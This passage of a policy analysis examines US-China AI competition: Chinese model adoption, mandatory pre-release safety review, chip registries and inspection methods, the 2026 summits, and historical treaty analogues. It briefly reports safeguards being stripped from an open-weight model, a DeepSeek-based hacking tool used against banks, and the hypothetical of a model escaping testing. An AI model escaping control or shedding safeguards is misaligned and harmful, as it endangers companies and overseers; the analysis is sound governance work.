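Foreign governments are interested too, as Rio de Janeiro's city government showed when it released its Qwen-based model in June 2026. But there is no reliable count of companies or governments that use Chinese models, so journalists often rely on traffic figures from the model-routing platform OpenRouter. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), it handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, 29 times as many as a year earlier. Six of the nine most popular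 models were Chinese:

| OpenRouter, week to 22 November 2026 | Tokens | Share of top nine | Share of all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Chinese models | 111 trillion | 85% | 53% |
| Three American models | 19 trillion | 15% | 9% |
| All other models | 80 trillion | – | 38% |

The totals by country seem to cover only the top nine models, so the full Chinese and American shares are probably higher than the last column shows. A single DeepSeek model accounted for 31 per cent of all traffic, so one company's success can greatly change the national figures.

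OpenRouter makes it easy to compare and switch models, so its customers probably care more about price than most. Its figures probably exaggerate the Chinese share because they leave out consumer apps, large cloud services and requests sent directly to developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They also leave out companies such as Airbnb that run Chinese models on their own servers, which has the opposite effect. The figures count tokens, which are a poor measure of revenue, and Yicai Global notes that non-Chinese models remain highly competitive for valuable tasks that customers pay for.

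Other measures of how much Americans use Chinese models also conflict. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese scientists engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. But Chinese models almost never appear in American patents, while Llama, ChatGPT and Claude appear often. Companies may avoid naming Chinese models in legal documents, so patents probably understate how much American businesses use them.

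### Price, regulation or distrust

Price and flexibility explain most of this adoption better than regulation does. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* quotes Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, calling Qwen "fast and cheap". Eastern Mirror's *American company faces China AI scrutiny* reports that DoorDash's code-review system sends difficult tasks to an American frontier model and simpler ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. DoorDash said this worked better than its previous arrangement and cost less, so it evidently did not choose Kimi because a safety review was delaying a better American model.

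The cost of review would also have little effect on American prices. Scott Alexander assumed that a developer's safety testing would cost $25 million a year. That is 0.5 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $5 billion, and customers would hardly notice if the company passed on the entire cost. A long delay would matter more, because customers might start using a rival's model while they waited.

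Distrust of the American government may also play a part, especially abroad. A customer who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer or any government decides, and rivals took advantage of this after the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June. But Chinese models have led on OpenRouter every week since the one that ended on 3 May, so the withdrawal cannot have put them in front. Access to Chinese models is not guaranteed either. The House report notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models.

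China also gains less from some of these users than one would expect from the numbers. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, and running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The Chinese government hopes for longer-term benefits. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models speed up the use of AI in factories, logistics and robotics, which generates real-world data. According to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, the commission expects developers to use such data to improve their models. This possibility is a reason to take Chinese adoption seriously, but much of the data would come from China's own factories, which American review rules do not affect.

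Mandatory review could damage American open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, warns against making companies choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The chairmen say the United States has no open-weight model that can compete on price and performance. An examiner would have good reason to be especially strict about open weights, since nobody can recall them after release. If review delayed American models for months while Chinese ones remained available to download, customers who wanted to run their own model would have even more reason to choose a Chinese one.

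Congress could avoid most of this harm by exempting weaker models, which are good enough for much of the work that companies now give to Chinese models. The conflict would remain for open-weight models near the frontier, which are the most useful and the most dangerous.

### Reviewing foreign models

Congress could require every model on the American market to pass the same review, wherever its developer is based. This would work best on Chinese companies that sell access to models that run on their own servers. They would lose American revenue if they refused the review, and the government could order internet companies to block them.

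A developer that gives its weights away has much less to lose. Alibaba, for example, would lose no fees if Airbnb had to stop using Qwen. However, examiners can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, as CAISI did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If a model failed, the law could bar American cloud companies from hosting it and businesses from using it. Most large companies would probably obey, but officials would struggle to find every copy, because anyone can adapt a model and rename it, as Anysphere did with a Moonshot model. The House chairmen therefore want an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product for buyers.

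The chairmen would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. Such a ban could reduce the danger of hidden flaws or political influence. But it depends on a model's origin, not its test results, so without a review law it would exclude harmless Chinese models and still allow dangerous American ones.

Neither approach would stop criminals. The House report says that an attacker can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In September 2026 an American developer found that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report also cites public accounts of an attacker using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model against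 several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions.

Only the Chinese government can stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights. Once the weights are public, a market-access rule can stop law-abiding companies from using the model, but not criminals.

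## Whether the United States and China could bind themselves together

An agreement with Washington could give Beijing a reason to stop Chinese developers from releasing dangerous models. It would also answer the complaint that review binds only one side. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and their governments announced talks on AI, but neither government publicly promised the other that it would test models before release.

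### What an agreement has to solve

The two governments would first have to agree on what to limit. They could restrict training runs above a certain size, the release of untested models, the use of new models inside companies, or military uses. A rule about releases is the easiest to write and to check, because a release is public. A rule about "dangerous AI" would leave each side to decide what counts as dangerous.

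The United States and China would also need a way to detect violations and a penalty large enough to deter cheating. Suppose a country gains g months of progress if it cheats unnoticed, and loses L months if the other side finds out and retaliates. On average, cheating sets the country back if the chance of detection is above g / (g + L).

Moonshot expects that losing all access to foreign computing would add at least six months to the interval between its major models, which gives a rough value for L. If L is six months, a 14 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a country from skipping a one-month review. Deterring a secret project that would gain it a year requires a 67 per cent chance. But Washington already restricted China's access to foreign data centres in November 2026, so it would probably have to relax those controls for a compliant China before it could threaten to restore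 them.

### The summits of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, to discuss the risks of AI. Trump's visit to Beijing two years later revived the idea of talks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and rare earths and does not mention AI, but *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety. A May commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credits the visit with making dialogue on AI more pragmatic.

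In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese officials first suspected that claims about Anthropic's Mythos model were American hype, or a pretext for keeping it from China. Then they worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this worry gives China a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication.

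The United States and China discussed AI during trade consultations a few days before Xi came to Washington in late September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails ahead of Xi summit* (2026) reports that just before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Xi said in his opening remarks that AI must always remain under human control.

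Both governments confirmed that they had agreed at the summit to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, adds that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises.

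The incident channel could be useful if, for example, an American model escaped a test and attacked a Chinese company. But Berkowitz notes that neither side has explained which incidents would justify using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November it was still not publicly known who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

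*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Of the official plans, this one bears most directly on mandatory review. Exchanging methods would not oblige anyone to use them, but it would be a necessary first step for two countries that want comparable tests.

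Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two leaders' approaches as opposites. A day later Trump said at the White House that he and Xi would work out joint guardrails, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported.

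Bessent gave the most specific account of what the leaders agreed. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says that no major military operation should start without a human involved. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. If so, the agreement is a poor test of whether either government would accept a rule that slowed its developers.

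It is unclear whether the new dialogue has met. The White House had promised the next exchange by November. China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that it was willing to continue the talks, according to the state agency Xinhua. On 8 October, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported, the ministry would not give a date for the first meeting and referred a reporter to the responsible department. On 17 November EconoTimes still described the session as due.

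None of the published commitments requires either country to test a model, delay a release or admit an inspector. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the September summit had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What inspectors could check

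A promise to test models before release would be fairly easy to verify. Each side can see what the other's companies release and can test open-weight models itself, as CAISI already does. If a Chinese examiner passed a model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon, American testers could find out, although by then anyone could have downloaded it. They could also test a closed model if its developer sold access to foreigners.

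Limits on training or internal use are much harder to check, because the work happens inside private buildings. Most proposals therefore start with the chips. About 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, would reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. The same run would take more than ten years on 750 H100s, which is about the size at which the new American licence rule for foreign data centres applies.

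Governments could keep a registry of advanced chips, recording each chip's serial number and owner from the factory onwards and requiring owners to report every sale. This is feasible because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's best AI chips. A registry would show who has enough chips for a large training run and which chips have disappeared, but not what anyone uses them for. It would also miss smuggled chips and, unless Beijing opened its factories to outsiders, chips made in China. For now, China makes few enough of its own chips that this gap matters less than smuggling.

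**Location checks.** A trusted server sends a chip a request, and the chip replies with a digital signature made with its secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing could not pass for one in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away, because its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler could still try to extract the secret key and put it in another device near the server. The check also cannot locate chips kept offline, although their failure to reply would be suspicious.

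In 2025, Nvidia developed optional software for checking the location of its chips. China was hostile to the general idea. That July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips could contain tracking or remote shutdown functions. Beijing would be more likely to accept location checks if both countries helped design them and could examine the code.

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, compare them with the registry, and check what a random sample of them is doing. If 1 per cent of the chips were working on a forbidden project, a check of 300 random chips would find at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. But this works only if inspectors know the data centre exists, they can read what a chip has been doing, and the operator cannot clear the evidence before they arrive.

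Developers could tell an inspectorate when they begin a large training run, how many chips it will use and what they intend to build. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such reports. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model's parameters, and the developer would later give inspectors a transcript of the training. Inspectors could repeat short stretches of the run to confirm that the transcript leads to the recorded parameters. If a saved record matched no declared run, they would know that the developer had carried out a secret one.

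This last method is the least ready. Existing chips were not designed to stop an owner from falsifying the chips' records, and a government has plenty of time to take a chip apart. Inspectors would also have to repeat parts of a training run without learning the developer's training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

The threshold would also need regular revision. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today would take fewer than 4,000 in two years, and a data centre of that size is much easier to hide. A treaty limiting training could therefore become harder to enforce each year, but a treaty about releases would not have this problem.

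### Foreign bribery

The United States has in the past restricted its own companies without waiting for other countries to do the same. In the mid-1970s, more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime to bribe foreign officials for business. Competitors in other rich countries faced no such law, and some countries, including Germany, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

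American companies complained that they were losing contracts, and they had some evidence. In a 1981 survey by the General Accounting Office, more than 30 per cent of companies with foreign business said they had lost some of it because of the law. James Hines compared American companies with their foreign competitors in *Forbidden Payment* (1995) and found that American business in countries where bribery was common fell sharply after 1977. He also found little sign that the law had made bribery less important there. For almost two decades, then, the United States put its own companies at a disadvantage and got little of the benefit it wanted.

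An attempt to negotiate a treaty at the United Nations failed soon after the act passed. In 1988 Congress loosened parts of the law and told the president to seek an agreement through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The Clinton administration pressed harder in the 1990s. By then, corruption scandals in Italy, France and elsewhere had made bribery embarrassing for European governments, and Transparency International, a campaign group founded in 1993, had gained the support of some large European companies. The OECD agreed on a recommendation in 1994 and a convention in 1997, which 33 countries signed that December. The convention took effect in 1999.

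The treaty took 20 years, and American pressure succeeded only when voters and companies in other countries wanted change too. China has never joined the convention. It made foreign bribery a crime in 2011, after ratifying a separate United Nations convention, but has hardly enforced the ban. The competition argument persisted even after dozens of countries had adopted the rule. In February 2025 Trump paused enforcement of the American law, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage. His administration resumed enforcement four months later under narrower guidelines.

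### Bank capital

Agreement on bank capital came much faster. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses, so a bank with more of it is safer but usually less profitable. After Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts in 1982, American banks turned out to have too little capital. In 1983 Congress told regulators to set minimum levels and to work with other countries on stronger standards. American banks objected that Japanese rivals with less capital could lend more cheaply.

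Negotiations on bank capital among the major financial countries moved slowly until January 1987, when the United States and Britain announced a joint standard and made clear that they might apply it to foreign banks that wanted to operate in New York and London. Losing access to both cities would have badly hurt any large international bank. Japan accepted the main points within the year, in return for a rule that let its banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from 12 countries, adopted the accord in July 1988. Banks had until the end of 1992 to hold capital worth 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk.

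The accord came about five years after the American law and 18 months after the deal with Britain. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that the accord was less a joint solution to a shared problem than a way for American politicians to move the cost of their own rules onto foreign banks. If they are right, the United States could bring Japan in without persuading it that banks were dangerous, because Japanese banks could not give up the American market.

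Washington has much less influence over Chinese developers that give their models away, so chips are a better source of leverage. Washington could offer China more computing power in return for tests of catastrophic risk, but that could reduce the United States' lead more than a safety review would. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips that China can buy under licence, so offering those might not achieve much.

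Basel also benefited from the fact that bank supervisors already knew how to read a balance sheet. AI examiners do not yet have an equally settled way to measure danger, so a Chinese and an American examiner could test the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it should go on sale.

### Acting first without acting alone for ever

If the United States acted first, it might have to wait as long for China to join as it did for the bribery convention. How much of its lead it would lose in that time depends on the rule. On the earlier assumptions, a 30-day wait before each release shortens the American lead by one month, whether China joins after five years or 20. A rule that made American development 5 per cent slower would put China five months ahead after 20 years. A law that slows research therefore needs an exit provision much more than a law that delays releases.

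| Design | If China never joins | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional duty | The strictest rules never start, or they lapse | Beijing's choices decide how safe American models are |
| Review with a deadline | American developers wait no longer than the law allows | A slow examiner lets untested models through |
| Sunset clause | The law ends unless Congress renews it | It can expire when the danger is greatest |
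| Mutual recognition of tests | Developers avoid repeat tests in allied countries only | Both countries need comparable tests first |
| Market-access rule | Chinese products still need to pass in the United States | Weak against developers that publish their weights |

The bribery convention could enter into force only after five of the ten largest exporters had ratified it, and those five had to account for at least 60 per cent of the ten countries' exports. This meant that no country had to take on the treaty's duties before many of its main competitors did. An AI agreement between two countries could simply start on the day both had passed the necessary laws.

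A condition in a domestic law is riskier. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, and by 30 per cent if other rich countries made comparable efforts, but it never moved to the higher target. Congress could likewise require basic tests at once and add limits on internal use only when China adopted them, but China might never do so. The condition should therefore apply only to rules that would put the United States at a disadvantage if it followed them alone, and not to rules that protect Americans whatever China does.

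Congress could instead suspend a rule if the American lead fell below, say, three months. This would reassure people who fear a slow loss of the lead, but it requires an agreed way to measure the lead. Kimi K3 would have triggered the suspension on one index but not on another. American developers would also have a reason to make Chinese models look good. Congress could reduce both problems by naming CAISI's unpublished tests as the measure before anyone knew the results.

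A sunset clause avoids the measurement problem because it depends only on the calendar. If a review law expired after three years, Congress would have to look at how long reviews had taken, what examiners had found and what China had done in the meantime. But opponents could end the law just by blocking a renewal vote. The American ban on certain assault weapons had a ten-year limit and ended in 2004 when Congress did not renew it.

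Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test results. The United States and the EU do this for many drug factory inspections, under an agreement they first signed in 1998 but did not fully implement for human medicines until 2019. Britain would be the obvious first partner for AI, since its institute and CAISI already assess models together. China's mandatory tests mostly cover political content and answers to simple questions, so an American examiner would have little to recognise yet. The United States and China would first need shared tests of whether models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and each might fear that the other would train its models to pass them.

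One law could combine these designs. It could give the examiner 30 days, apply to every frontier model on the American market, expire after a few years, and leave limits on internal use to an agreement with China. This would answer much of the complaint about unequal rules and limit what the United States would lose if China refused to agree.

### Cheating, distrust and secrecy

Sceptics can point to the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The convention provided for no routine inspections. If China secretly broke an AI agreement in the same way, it would carry on while the United States slowed down.

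Supporters of an agreement can cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the gates of missile factories, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The treaty lasted for decades between countries that trusted each other very little, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. However, it covered large objects that inspectors could count. AI chips can be counted too, but a model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, so a violation can be impossible to reverse.

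In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that many agreements fail because inspections that reveal enough to prove a country's compliance also reveal enough to make it vulnerable. This problem is acute for AI because a data centre that trains chatbots may also be used by an intelligence agency, and a map of such sites would help an enemy plan an attack. American companies would also worry that an inspector might steal a model's weights.

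Chow reports that former American officials think AI talks could give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably hopes to learn about the United States in the same way, and each side has a reason to say as little as possible. Inspectors could limit what they learn by counting chips without examining models, or both sides could use inspectors from a third country. The two countries could also exempt military sites, but then neither could be sure that the other was not training a forbidden model there.

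The two governments have little trust in each other. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) cites a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of stealing frontier AI on an "industrial scale". Asia Times reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Washington announced its latest chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China also has reason to doubt that American promises will last, because on his first day back in office Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI testing.

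Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts in the ABC News article expect modest steps at most.

The sceptics' case is strong against a treaty that would stop or limit training, because a country could gain a lot by cheating and inspectors might not catch it. Their case is much weaker against a promise to test models for catastrophic risks before release. A country that broke this promise would gain about a month, its rival could repeat the tests, and neither would have to open a military site. China could add such tests to its existing approval system, but would have to extend that system to open-weight models. Like any review of releases, the promise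 would not protect anyone from a model that escaped during development.
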